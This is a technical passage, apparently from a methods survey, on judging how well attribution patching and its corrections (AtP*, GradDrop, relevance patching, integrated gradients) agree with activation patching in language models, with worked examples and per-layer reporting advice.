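In most models, the great majority of components have almost no effect on a given task. Their order is mostly noise, which lowers Spearman and tau without affecting any decision. Reporting rank statistics twice, first for all components and then for those with a measured effect above a stated threshold, addresses this. The threshold has to apply to measured effects because a threshold on estimates would remove the important components that the estimator missed.

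Near-zero components can also inflate the Pearson correlation. They cluster densely at the origin, so a few large components can produce a strong linear correlation. Zhang and Wang scored features from sparse autoencoders at two layers of GPT-2 small. After dropping features with measured effects below 0.00000001, they found correlations above 0.999 across the remaining features, about 2,500 per layer. They do not report a rank correlation or top-k recall, so it is unclear whether a few large features dominate the correlation, as A does in the invented example.

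Very small measured effects may be inaccurate because computers store numbers with limited precision, and subtracting two nearly equal outputs magnifies the rounding error. Zhang and colleagues checked this by recomputing the last step of the model's output in 64-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic. Their correction for attribution patching lowered the error on Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26% when measured against the 32-bit reference, but by 10% to 23% against the 64-bit one, so part of the apparent gain depended on the numerical precision of the reference.

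### Verified recall

Top-k recall counts the important components that the estimates missed but does not indicate how far down the list they are. Kramár and colleagues designed a measure that does, for researchers who follow Nanda's advice to check the highest estimates with real patching. The researcher computes all the estimates, then patches components one by one in decreasing order of absolute estimate. The cost of verified recall is the total compute, in forward passes, until the K components with the largest measured effects have all appeared:

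cost for K = cost of the estimates + number of exact checks needed to reach all K

A perfect ordering would need K checks. In the invented example, finding A takes one check, but finding both A and B takes six, because B has the lowest estimate.

A case from Zhang and Wang shows how much agreement depends on K. On 50 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, head 11 in layer 4 had the seventh-largest measured effect, 0.765, but its estimate of 0.174 ranked only 27th. Finding the top seven heads by checking them in order of estimated effect therefore takes at least 27 checks. But this head was the only one of the true top 26 missing from the estimated top 26, so the same 27 checks are enough to find all 26, and the error hardly matters for a circuit of that size.

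To compare methods with a single number, Kramár and colleagues divide each cost by K and take a weighted average on a logarithmic scale:

log(relative cost) = Σ (1/K) · log(cost for K / K) / Σ (1/K)

The sums run over all values of K. Each term is weighted by 1/K, so values from 1 to 10 count about as much as values from 10 to 100. A relative cost of 1 is perfect. The six components above give 1.45, not counting the compute needed for the estimates.

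Finding all of the K largest effects is a strict requirement, because one badly misranked component can determine how much compute the search takes. Kramár and colleagues therefore also measured the compute needed to find 90% of them. On two prompt pairs in the language model Pythia-12B, this comparison showed that AtP*, their corrected version of attribution patching, badly misranked only a small minority of components. The summary number can also understate the value of a careful method. AtP* runs extra backward passes before the first check, so it looks inefficient on prompts where plain attribution patching has missed nothing.

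Verified recall is a benchmark measure, since calculating it requires the measured effects of all components. In ordinary use, a researcher who has checked 50 components cannot tell from those checks alone whether the 51st matters. Verified recall also doesn't measure effect sizes. Kramár and colleagues tested only ranks and, like Nanda, did not worry about false positives, since checking removes them. If a researcher instead puts the components with the top k estimates into a circuit without checking them, the false positives remain. Each missed component then leaves room for a wrong one, so top-k recall is the better statistic.

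### Signed and absolute scores

Ranking edges by the absolute value of their scores is right for finding every edge that matters, but it hides the direction of their effects. On IOI, Syed and colleagues found mostly negative scores for edges from name mover heads and mostly positive scores for edges from the heads that work against the correct name. Absolute values put both groups at the top of the same list, so the signs are needed to tell them apart.

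An estimator that got every magnitude right but every sign wrong would agree perfectly with the measured effects on absolute scores. The Pearson correlation, the slope and the relative error should therefore use signed scores, while rankings of importance should use absolute scores. The fraction of matching signs among components with large measured effects is also worth reporting.

Agreement also depends on whether absolute values are taken before or after averaging over prompts. If a head has an effect of +2 on one prompt and −2 on another, the absolute value of its average effect is 0, but the average of its absolute effects is 2. Kramár and colleagues use the absolute value of the average for measured effects and the average of absolute values for estimates. They chose this mismatch so that effects with opposite signs would not cancel and hide an important component. But it would make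 even a perfect estimator appear to overestimate this head's effect. Measuring approximation error alone requires using the same order for both.

A researcher can similarly compute the error on each prompt and then average the errors, or average the scores across prompts and then compare the averages. If the errors on two prompts are +1 and −1, the first procedure gives an average absolute error of 1 and the second gives 0. Averaging per-prompt errors suits explanations of single outputs, while comparing averaged scores suits claims about a component's average role in a task. For relative errors, dividing each prompt's error by the total effect on that prompt before averaging gives a prompt with tiny effects as much influence as one with large effects.

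### Confidence intervals

Exact effects vary from prompt to prompt, so agreement depends on the set of prompts. Bootstrapping estimates how much agreement would vary between sets. Zhang and Wang draw a new set of prompts from their sample with replacement, keep all the components of each drawn prompt together, and recalculate the statistic. They repeat this 1,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95% interval.

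Resampling components instead would usually give intervals that are too narrow, because errors on the same prompt tend to be correlated. Zhang and colleagues looked at the errors of all the neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-9B on one prompt at a time. In 43% to 51% of cases, depending on the task, at least three quarters of the errors had the same sign. A plot of 14,336 neurons on one prompt therefore provides little evidence about other prompts. If the researcher patched only some of the neurons and wants to make a claim about all of them, the bootstrap should resample neurons as well as prompts.

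Prompts can also depend on one another, for example when one is a copy of another with the names swapped. Zhang and colleagues therefore resampled whole groups of linked prompts. They used the same draws for both methods, so that an unusually hard set of prompts would affect both equally. They repeated this 20,000 times, but after correcting for 360 comparisons, only 1.39 draws remained in each tail. The ends of the corrected confidence intervals are therefore imprecise, because they depend on one or two extreme draws.

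Zhang and Wang give intervals for many of their error figures but not for the ranking results on IOI and the year task, so small differences between the tau values in the table above may be chance. They found that the overall benefit of their correction method settled after about 10 to 15 prompts. That many may be enough to estimate average errors, but a statistic that depends on a few top components may need more.

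A statistic can have a narrow interval and still be unsuitable. If component A dominated on every prompt, the Pearson correlation would be close to 0.99 in every resample, even though the other five components would still be in the wrong order.

### Held-out prompts

Plain attribution patching has no settings to fit, so one set of prompts is enough to test it. If a researcher uses measured effects to choose between estimators, set a threshold or learn a correction, the agreement on those prompts is likely to be too high, and the final figure should come from other prompts.

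Zhang and colleagues used 50 groups of prompts to learn corrections for attention heads and another 100 to evaluate them, keeping each prompt pair and its reverse on the same side of the split. Half of the IOI groups used different templates or names, to test whether agreement holds for new wording. On the held-out IOI prompts, one learned correction raised the error of the average effects in Qwen2.5-7B by 52%.

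## Breaking agreement down by layer and component type

A single agreement figure for a whole model can hide large errors, because effects in different layers often differ greatly in size. Take an invented model with two layers of three components each:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured effects | 1, 2, 3 | 11, 12, 13 |
| Estimates | 3, 2, 1 | 13, 12, 11 |

Over all six components, the Pearson correlation is 0.948. Within each layer it is −1, because the estimates put the three components in reverse order. The estimates correctly show only that layer 2 matters more than layer 1.

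The numerator of the Pearson correlation splits into two parts, which shows where the 0.948 comes from:

Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) = Σₗ nₗ(x̄ₗ − x̄)(ȳₗ − ȳ) + Σₗ Σ(xᵢ − x̄ₗ)(yᵢ − ȳₗ)

Here l runs over the layers, nₗ is the number of components in layer l, and x̄ₗ and ȳₗ are that layer's average estimate and average measured effect. The inner sum in the last term covers only the components of layer l. The first part depends only on the layer averages and equals 150, while the second depends on differences within layers and equals −4. Their sum, 146, divided by the denominator of 154 gives 0.948.

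Correlating the layer averages, with one point per layer, shows whether the estimates find the right layers. Here that correlation is 1, but two points almost always give 1 or −1. To measure agreement within layers, a researcher can subtract each list's layer averages from its values and correlate the remainders, which gives −1 here. The correlation of layer averages is relevant to Nanda's observation that information moves to the end of an IOI sentence around layers 7 and 8, but a claim that particular heads in those layers move it needs agreement within the layers.

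Pooling can also make good estimates look bad. If the estimates were 1, 2, and 3 in both layers, they would correlate perfectly with the measured effects within each layer, but the pooled correlation would be only 0.161. The only error would be that each layer 2 estimate is 10 too low.

### What to report for each layer

A per-layer report starts by separating component types, since a residual stream and a single head have effects on different scales. For each type, it then gives five numbers per layer:

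1. the number of components, and of prompts if the points are not averages
2. the correlation between estimates and measured effects
3. the regression slope for predicting measured effects from estimates
4. the signed bias, which is the average of estimate minus measured effect
5. the layer's share of the total error

In symbols, the last two are:

signed bias of layer l = (1/nₗ) Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ), summed over layer l

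share of total error = Σ|xᵢ − yᵢ| over layer l / Σ|xᵢ − yᵢ| over all layers

For the two invented sets of estimates, the report would look like this:

| Estimates | Layer | Count | Correlation | Slope | Signed bias | Share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed within layers | 1 | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| Reversed within layers | 2 | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| Too low in layer 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
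| Too low in layer 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −10 | 100% |

No single column is enough, because the bias column doesn't show the first problem and the correlation and slope columns don't show the second. Bias can also be zero when every estimate is half the size it should be, if positive and negative effects in the layer cancel, but the slope would then be 2.

A layer's share of the total error shows whether its poor correlation matters. A layer that does nothing for the task will often have a correlation near zero, which is harmless if the layer contributes only 0.1% of the error. In GPT-2 small, each layer has one twelfth of the attention heads, so a layer with 30% of the error has more than three times its proportional share.

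The count is needed because a correlation within a layer is computed from few points. With 12 heads and a correlation of 0.5, the standard 95% interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.83. Each layer has only one MLP output and one residual stream at each token position, so for these components a correlation within a layer has to be computed over positions or prompts. Unlike a correlation across heads, it tests whether the estimates show at which positions, or on which prompts, that layer matters.

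### Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs

The type of component can matter more than the choice of model. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared two attribution methods with activation patching in eight language models. One was plain attribution patching, and the other was the paper's own method, relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a coefficient from a different backward calculation. The researchers generated 100 IOI prompt pairs in which the two names trade roles, used the logit difference as the metric, and patched the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs. The table gives each method's Pearson correlations with activation patching.

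| Model | AtP: attention | AtP: residual stream | AtP: MLP | RelP: attention | RelP: residual stream | RelP: MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.979 | 0.753 | 0.195 | 0.962 | 0.968 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.961 | 0.671 | 0.551 | 0.982 | 0.884 | 0.993 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.461 | 0.740 | 0.006 | 0.965 | 0.853 | 0.956 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.981 | 0.728 | 0.507 | 0.986 | 0.898 | 0.967 |
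| Pythia-410M | 0.879 | 0.695 | 0.501 | 0.903 | 0.874 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.933 | 0.684 | 0.717 | 0.965 | 0.922 | 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.395 | 0.230 | 0.471 | 0.569 | 0.549 | 0.622 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.942 | 0.391 | 0.910 | 0.956 | 0.769 | 0.952 |

For plain attribution patching, the median correlation over the eight models is 0.94 for attention outputs, 0.69 for the residual stream and 0.50 for MLP outputs. In GPT-2 small, the same method on the same prompts gives 0.979 for attention outputs and 0.195 for MLP outputs, so a researcher who tested only one component type would report a very different result depending on which they chose.

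RelP has the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception is attention in GPT-2 small, where AtP's is slightly higher. The largest gain is for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, where the correlation with the measured effects is 0.006 for AtP and 0.956 for RelP. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues describe the gains for attention as smaller. In six of the eight models, the two methods' attention correlations differ by less than 0.04, but the correlation rises from 0.461 with AtP to 0.965 with RelP in GPT-2 Large, and from 0.395 to 0.569 in Qwen2-7B.

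Both methods agree poorly with activation patching in Qwen2-7B. RelP's best result there is a correlation of 0.622, for MLP outputs, so a linear fit to its scores explains only 39% of the variation in measured effects. Model size may be the reason, because Qwen2-7B is the largest model in the table and RelP does far better on Qwen2-0.5B, from the same family. However, one large model is too little evidence to be confident about this.

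These correlations pool all the layers of a model, so they have the weakness shown in the two-layer example. They also can't show whether the scores are the right size.

Errors on other prompts follow a similar ordering. Zhang and Wang ran Pythia-410M on factual prompts, replaced one token at random, and found a median relative error of 4.1% for attention heads but 45.4% for the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, the figures were 5.1% and 42.1%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, they were 5.4% for heads and 45.6% for whole MLP outputs.

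Agreement also depends on whether a researcher patches an MLP neuron before or after its activation function, the curved function applied to the sum of the neuron's inputs. In Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found a median error of 35.2% when they patched before the function and 4.3% when they patched after it. Pythia-2.8B showed a similar gap, 35.4% against 6.2%. "MLP neurons" is therefore too imprecise a label for a row in an agreement table. The gap is also in some tension with their main conclusion, that most of the error comes from the rest of the network and little from the curve at the patched component, because only the activation function separates the two patching points.

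### The first MLP layer

The worst estimates in GPT-2 small often come from the MLP in the first layer, usually called MLP0. Nanda saw this in his original notebook, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, including Nanda, show the same problem in GPT-2 Large and Pythia-410M.

Nanda's explanation starts with GPT-2 using the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the input and vectors into logits at the output. These two jobs call for different vectors, and he thinks MLP0 resolves the conflict by acting as an extended embedding. It computes a second, more useful encoding of each token, which later layers read instead of the token's original vector. On this account, patching MLP0 at the second "John" effectively changes that word to "Mary" for the rest of the model. There are only about 50,000 possible tokens, and the points on the line between the encodings of "John" and "Mary" mostly correspond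 to none of them. Training therefore hasn't pushed later layers to respond linearly along that line, so the slope at "John" may be a poor guide to what happens at "Mary".

The shared matrix can't fully explain the problem, since the Pythia models use separate input and output matrices and Pythia-410M has the same problem. The idea of a second encoding of the token may still apply to Pythia-410M.

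Nanda's second explanation also covers the residual stream. LayerNorm rescales the stream to a standard size before each attention or MLP block, so a patch's effect depends on its size relative to the rest of the stream. Late in the model, one head's output is a small part of the stream. After the first layer, the stream contains little besides the token's embedding and the first layer's outputs, so replacing MLP0's output changes much of it. Patching the residual stream itself replaces all of it at that position.

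A stream with only two numbers, u and v, is enough to see the effect. Let the metric be u after rescaling:

M = u / √(u² + v²)

At (1, 0), M is 1 and both of its slopes are 0, so attribution patching predicts no effect for any patch. That prediction is nearly right for a small patch to (1, 0.1), which lowers M by only 0.005, but it misses the entire effect of replacing the whole stream with (0, 1), which lowers M from 1 to 0.

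A single layer like this can ruin a pooled correlation. Suppose the estimates are exact for five later MLPs with effects of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, but the estimate for MLP0 is 0 when its measured effect is 10. The correlation over all six is −0.60, and without MLP0 it is 1. The figure of 0.006 for GPT-2 Large may therefore reflect a bad estimate for MLP0 more than bad estimates everywhere. Recomputing the correlation without the first layer would test this, and it requires no new measurements if the effects have already been measured.

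Attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small also behave differently from later ones. Zhang and Wang estimated how quickly the curvature of M changes as a head's activation moves from its clean to its corrupted value. The median was 0.065 in the first layer, 0.001 to 0.002 in the middle of the network and 0.0001 in the last layer. They expected such a decline because a later head has fewer layers after it to make its effect nonlinear. Gemma-2-2B showed no such decline. Its layer medians stayed between about 0.0001 and 0.0009, with occasional spikes in layers 3 and 7. Distrusting the early layers is therefore a reasonable default for GPT-2 small, but it needs checking in any other model.

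### Errors in the middle of Pythia-410M

Pythia-410M on the IOI task had the lowest Kendall's tau in the earlier table. Zhang and Wang took the quarter of heads with the largest measured effects and plotted their reliability score, a gradient-based prediction of the relative error, for each layer. The high scores, which predict larger errors, cluster in the middle of the model, in layers 11 to 15 of 24. Zhang and Wang identify these as the layers of the model's IOI circuit.

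If the estimates are worst in the layers that contain the circuit, an average over all layers understates the problem for finding the circuit, because the other layers contribute many heads with small effects and small errors. For the same reason, each layer's share of the error should be reported next to its correlation.

However, the plot is indirect evidence, because the score predicts error without measuring it. Across 3,600 heads and neurons in this model, the score had a Spearman correlation of 0.48 with the true relative error. Selection could also explain part of the pattern. If most of the heads with large effects are in the middle layers, the other layers contribute few points to the plot, and their values are less certain. Plotting the difference between the estimated and measured effect for every head, with the number of heads in each layer, would show where the errors are.

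### Two robot models with opposite results

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* shows how much agreement can differ between two models that do similar tasks. GR00T N1.7 and π0.5 both take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. The researchers sampled 10,000 time steps from recorded demonstrations and changed only the instruction, for example by reversing a direction, substituting a synonym or deleting the text. They then patched clean activations into the corrupted run in each model's action expert, the part that generates the movements, and measured the error in the predicted movement.

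In GR00T N1.7, estimates and measured effects had a Pearson correlation of 0.946 and a Spearman correlation of 0.972. In π0.5, the correlations were 0.089 and 0.097, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

The layer patterns also differ between the two models. GR00T's action expert has 32 layers that alternate between cross-attention, which reads from the part of the model that processes the images and the instruction, and self-attention, which does not. The estimated effects are largest in layers 0 to 10 and peak at every second layer, just after cross-attention. In π0.5, the estimates are largest in the first few layers, around layer 6 and after layer 12. The researchers hypothesize that the difference comes from how each model feeds the instruction into its action expert, but the models also differ in many other ways.

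For π0.5, attribution patching underestimated the effects of most layers, and the errors were especially large where the estimate had the wrong sign. In layers 2, 3, 5 and 14, the estimates were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the measured effects were between about −0.05 and −0.35. Restoring the clean activation in these layers clearly reduced the error in the movement, but attribution patching predicted a very small increase.

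The researchers then left out the reversed directions and recalculated. For π0.5, the Spearman correlation rose from 0.097 to 0.251 (p = 0.067), while the Pearson correlation barely moved, from 0.089 to 0.097. They read this as better agreement on the order of the effects but not on their size. The evidence for better ordering is weak, because a correlation of zero remains plausible and they chose what to exclude after seeing the results. The sign errors are real, but the method still agrees poorly with activation patching in this model after they are removed.

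The written account of the remaining errors is inconsistent. In one place, the researchers report that the underestimation is worst in the early layers, and they attribute this to the number of nonlinear steps between those layers and the output. In another, they report that the estimates for instructions other than reversed directions track the measured effects reasonably well in early layers and fall short in later ones. A table of signed bias by layer and type of instruction would resolve this. Either way, distance from the output is unlikely to be the full explanation, because GR00T's effects are also largest in its early layers and the estimates there are good.

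GR00T's high correlation needs a breakdown by layer too. The published p-values imply 98 points for GR00T and 63 for π0.5, which would fit seven variants of the instruction in 14 and 9 layers. Suppose an estimator ordered 14 layers perfectly but shuffled the seven variants at random within each layer. If effects from different layers never overlapped in size, its expected Spearman correlation would be about 0.995, above GR00T's 0.972. The effects in a real model do overlap, so GR00T's estimates probably carry some information within layers. The study's conclusions about which kinds of wording matter most at a given layer depend on that information, but the pooled correlation alone doesn't establish that it exists.

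The researchers also used the attribution scores to choose which layers to patch. Like sampling only the highest-scoring components, this can miss layers that matter but received low scores.

### When attribution measures something else

A low correlation between attribution and patching does not always mean that an approximation has failed. The attribution score in *reward-lens* does not estimate a patching effect, so the paper's low correlation is not the worst result so far, even though it looks that way at first.

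The library is for reward models, which read a prompt and a response and give the response a single score. The score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final residual stream, with the weights in a vector w. Since the stream is a sum of everything the layers have added to it, the score splits exactly into one term per component:

score = w · embedding + Σ (w · attention output + w · MLP output) + constant

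The sum runs over the layers. Each term is a component's direct contribution, the amount its output adds to the final score without passing through any later component. *reward-lens* calls this component attribution. Patching also captures indirect effects, which arise when the component's output changes the outputs of later layers.

*reward-lens* compares direct contributions with patching effects for 64 components, the attention and MLP outputs of 32 layers, in two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. The Spearman correlation between the sizes of the two scores averaged −0.256 in Skywork and −0.027 in ArmoRM. On a Skywork example about helpfulness, the three largest direct contributions came from the last three MLPs, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91. The three largest patching effects came from the first MLP, the second MLP and the first attention layer, at 30.31, 11.53 and 6.09.

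Direct contribution and patching can rank components in opposite orders, as a small invented model shows. Component A outputs 1, a later component B outputs five times A, and the score is A + B, or 6. The direct contributions are 1 for A and 5 for B. Replacing A with 0 also sets B to 0, so it changes the score by −6, while replacing only B with 0 changes it by −5. Patching therefore ranks A first, although B has the larger direct contribution. Attribution patching would give the same values as patching, −6 for A and −5 for B, because the gradient includes A's effect through B as well as its direct effect.

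Late layers have few components after them, so most of their influence is direct. Early layers can influence everything that follows, so their effect can be mostly indirect. *reward-lens* gives redundancy as a second reason, since parallel paths may compensate when a late MLP changes. Redundancy can't explain why the last MLP has a near-zero patching effect, because only the final normalisation and the weighted sum come after it. Its contribution may be large but nearly the same for both responses, so that swapping it changes little.

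The patching results also have problems. Each correlation comes from a single pair of responses, which the paper acknowledges. The two responses in a pair can differ in many ways, unlike the matched prompts in the IOI task. The effect for the first MLP is 30.31, almost five times the average gap of 6.4 between Skywork's scores for preferred and rejected responses on helpfulness. The swap may therefore have pushed the model into a state it would never reach on real text.

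None of this is evidence about whether attribution patching works in reward models. To test that, one would multiply each component's activation difference by the gradient of the score, on the same pairs of responses, and compare the result with the patching effects layer by layer.

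## Finding the cause of disagreement and choosing a better estimate

When an estimate and a measured effect describe the same swap, the gap between them comes from curvature in M. A transformer has several sources of curvature, and each remedy works on only some of them, so it helps to start by diagnosing the components with the largest errors. There may be only a few such components. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, four accounted for 80% of attribution patching's error on GPT-2. A component's error on one set of prompts also closely tracked its error on another, so a diagnosis from a few prompts will probably hold for others.

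A simple way to diagnose a disagreement is to move the component's activation from its clean to its corrupted value in ten equal steps, rerun the later layers after each step, and plot M. This takes ten forward passes. If the plot is straight but the estimate is wrong, the attribution and patching calculations probably use different settings, such as a different metric or endpoint. If M stays flat at first and then changes sharply, the clean activation is in a saturated region, where small changes have almost no effect.

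### Saturation and averaged gradients

Suppose M is a sigmoid of a single activation a, M = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), which rises from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. The activation is 6 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Replacing the clean value with the corrupted one lowers M from 0.9975 to 0.5, a measured effect of −0.4975.

The slope at 6 is about 0.00247, so attribution patching predicts −6 × 0.00247, or about −0.0148. This is only 3% of the actual effect, so the result is a false negative. The slope at 0 is 0.25, which would predict −1.5, about three times the actual effect. On this prompt pair, attribution patching would miss the component in the noising direction and exaggerate its effect in the denoising direction.

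Integrated gradients (IG) avoids relying on one endpoint. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed it in 2017 to work out which inputs drive a network's prediction. It uses the fact that adding up the slopes along the whole path gives the exact change:

M(a′) − M(a) = ∫₀¹ (a′ − a) · ∇M(a + t(a′ − a)) dt

A computer approximates the integral by averaging the slope at a few points. If we divide the path from 6 to 0 into three equal parts, the slopes at the midpoints are 0.0066 at 5, 0.0452 at 3 and 0.1966 at 1. Their average is 0.0828, and multiplying it by −6 gives −0.4969, almost exactly the measured effect.

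The result depends heavily on where the points lie:

| Activation values where the slope is taken | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 6 (clean end) | −0.0148 |
| 0 (corrupted end) | −1.5 |
| 6 and 0 | −0.757 |
| 3 | −0.271 |
| 6, 4 and 2 | −0.250 |
| 6, 4.8, 3.6, 2.4 and 1.2 | −0.349 |
| 5, 3 and 1 | −0.4969 |
| *Measured effect* | *−0.4975* |

The rows that start at 6 and stop short of 0 follow the spacing that Hanna and colleagues use in their IG method, described below. This spacing includes the clean end but leaves out the corrupted end, so a saturated clean activation pulls the estimate towards zero. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses midpoints instead, which takes no extra compute. Doubling the number of points cuts the error to about a quarter with midpoints, but only halves it with the original spacing. Both rates assume the points are already close enough together to follow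 the curve.

The output metric can saturate too. If the metric is the log-probability of the right answer and the model is almost certain of it on the clean prompt, the gradient is close to zero for every component. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports attribution patching scores that correlated negatively with measured effects once training had converged. It notes that the method works best when gradients are reasonably large, and it uses IG on components to fix the problem. Switching to the logit difference takes less compute and is a good first step, since that metric doesn't level off as the model becomes more certain.

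### Saturated attention

The effect in the sigmoid example also occurs inside attention heads. A head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at that position and every earlier one. The dot product of the query and each key is a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head's output is the average of a third set of vectors, the values, using those weights.

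Kramár and colleagues point out that when only one key changes, softmax reduces to a sigmoid of that key's score. A head that gives one token 99.75% of its attention is therefore at point 6 in the example. A token that the head ignores is at the other flat end of the sigmoid. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small weight α becomes large only once its score has risen by about log(1/α). For a weight of 0.0025, this is 6.0, the same distance as in the example.

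AtP*, the corrected version of attribution patching, deals with this by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after it. For queries, the steps are:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and store the queries.
2. Run the clean prompt and store the keys and attention weights. A backward pass then gives the gradient of M with respect to each weight.
3. Combine each corrupted query with the clean keys and apply softmax to get the weights that the patch would produce.
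4. Subtract the clean weights, multiply each difference by its gradient, and add up the products.

Keys take more work, because one key affects the weights at every later position. Redoing each softmax for each key would take computation that grows with the cube of the prompt length. Kramár and colleagues reduce this to the square with a shortcut. When one key's score changes, the other tokens keep their shares relative to one another, so the new weight depends only on the old weight α and the change in score:

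new weight = sigmoid( log(α / (1 − α)) + change in score )

The other weights all grow or shrink by the same factor. The correction for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes.

If the score falls by 6 in the example, the formula gives a new weight of exactly 0.5. Suppose M falls in proportion to the attention weight moved away from this token, and moving all of it would lower M by 4. Plain attribution patching then estimates an effect of −0.06, while the corrected version estimates −1.99, which matches the measured effect.

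Kramár and colleagues tested the correction in 2024 on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one pair of prompts, the model had to name the country Barcelona is in for the first prompt and the country Beijing is in for the second. In the largest model, plain attribution patching gave low ranks to many queries and keys with large measured effects, and patching many of them changed an attention weight substantially. Recomputing the softmax removed many of these false negatives. The plots show gains in ranks and in the compute needed for the search, but the researchers say they have no evidence on how closely the estimates match the size of the effects.

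The correction recomputes only the softmax that the patched query or key feeds directly. If a component in layer 3 works by changing a saturated attention weight in layer 8, the method still uses a linear approximation of that later softmax. The correction therefore doesn't improve estimates for patching whole head outputs, as in the running example. Kramár and colleagues describe an extension for edges that end in a query or key, which covers the softmax in the later head.

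### Effects that cancel

A component can affect the output directly through the residual stream or indirectly by changing what later layers do. If the two effects have opposite signs, a small error in one can bring the estimated total close to zero. Suppose a component's direct effect is +1.00 and its indirect effect through one later layer is −0.90, for a total of +0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, at −0.99, the estimated total is +0.01.

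Kramár and colleagues correct this with a procedure called GradDrop, which breaks up the cancellation:

1. Run the backward pass, but set the gradient through the first layer's output to zero, so that no influence passing through that layer counts.
2. Multiply the resulting gradients by the activation differences to get an estimate for every component.
3. Repeat for each of the model's L layers.
4. For each component, add up the absolute values of the L estimates and divide by L − 1.

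Dividing by L − 1 corrects for the component's own layer, where dropping the gradient always gives zero. A component with only a direct effect therefore keeps the magnitude of its original score.

If the component in the example is in a 24-layer model, dropping the later layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 1.00. Dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping each of the other 22 layers gives 0.01. These estimates add up to 1.22, and dividing by 23 gives 0.053. That is about five times the plain estimate and may be enough to put the component on a shortlist, but it is only about half the true effect. Averaging absolute values also discards the sign. GradDrop is therefore useful for finding components that need an exact check, but its scores shouldn't be read as effect sizes.

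To check for cancellation, Kramár and colleagues divide the direct effect by the total effect. This ratio is 10 in the example, and its median was 0.77 among neurons in Pythia-12B that have a direct effect. The three largest false negatives that GradDrop corrected had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The first two fit cancellation between direct and indirect effects. The third neuron had no direct effect, so if cancellation was the cause, it must have been between different indirect paths.

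GradDrop needs L extra backward passes, or the equivalent of (L + 1)/2 if the software reuses intermediate results. For GPT-2 small, that is 12 or 6.5 passes. Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on the number of prompt pairs, because cancellation tends to be specific to one pair and matters less in an average. Kramár and colleagues recommend the full AtP* for a single pair. For averages over many pairs, they recommend only the softmax correction for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

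On the IOI task, AtP* looked notably worse when the researchers measured effects by denoising, and they had no satisfactory explanation. GradDrop can also overestimate a component's effect when a backup head compensates for the patch. The measured effect really is close to zero in that case, but dropping the layer with the backup head removes the compensation and raises the estimate.

### Normalisation, activation functions and relevance patching

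Relevance patching (RelP) changes the backward pass itself to get the coefficient, ρ, that it uses in place of the gradient:

RelP estimate for i = (a′ − a) · ρ(a)

The coefficients come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that divides a network's output among its inputs, one layer at a time, while trying to keep the total constant. The software runs the clean prompt as usual, but during the backward pass it treats certain factors as constants even though they depend on the activations. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues describe a separate rule for each type of operation.

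**Normalisation.** RelP holds LayerNorm's divisor, the standard deviation of the residual stream, at its clean value. In the earlier two-number example, M = u/√(u² + v²), the ordinary gradient at (1, 0) predicted no effect for any patch. With the divisor held at 1, M behaves like u, so the estimated effect of replacing the stream with (0, 1) is −1, which equals the true effect.

The same rule creates an error when (1.1, 0) replaces (1, 0). LayerNorm removes the difference in length, so M does not change. The ordinary gradient correctly predicts 0, but the rule predicts +0.1. Kramár and colleagues analysed a similar case geometrically and found that a constant divisor helps when the two streams have the same length, and almost always when their directions differ by more than 60 degrees. It often hurts when the patch is small. This suggests using the rule for the residual stream and early layers,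 but not necessarily for single heads or neurons late in the model. Nanda proposed the constant divisor in connection with his original method, and Kramár and colleagues did not test it on real models.

**Activation functions.** Many language models use GELU, which multiplies a neuron's input x by Φ(x), a number between 0 and 1 that grows with x. RelP treats Φ(x) as a constant. If the input falls from 2 to 0, the neuron's output drops by 1.95. The gradient gives an estimate of 2.17, while RelP's rule gives the correct value.

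The rule is exact there because the patch takes the input to zero. If the input instead falls from 2 to −2, the output drops by 2.00, but the rule predicts a drop of 3.91. The rule also doesn't correct for saturation in neurons that are off on the clean prompt. When the input rises from −3 to 3, the output rises by 3.00, but the rule predicts a change of 0.008 and the gradient predicts −0.07.

There are two other ways to handle this curve. The simpler is to patch the neuron after its activation function. Kramár and colleagues do this because, in their setup, it brings M closer to a straight line without changing the measured effect. For edges that end in a neuron, they also describe a correction like the one for softmax. It estimates the neuron's new input with a gradient, then applies the activation function exactly. If the estimated input were right, this would recover the full rise of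 3.00.

**Gated products.** The MLPs in some newer models multiply two computed values. If both fall from 1 to 0, their product falls by 1, but the gradient attributes −1 to each factor, for a total of −2. RelP halves the gradient so that the two shares add up to −1. This works when an upstream patch removes both factors. If the patch removes only one, the measured effect is −1 but the halved estimate is −0.5. Halving also underestimates the effect of small changes to both factors. When each falls from 1 to 0.9, the product falls by 0.19, while the gradient estimate is a fall of 0.20 and the halved estimate is a fall of 0.10.

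For linear layers, the basic rule is the same as the ordinary gradient. Variants reduce noise or give more weight to positive contributions, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used only the basic rule.

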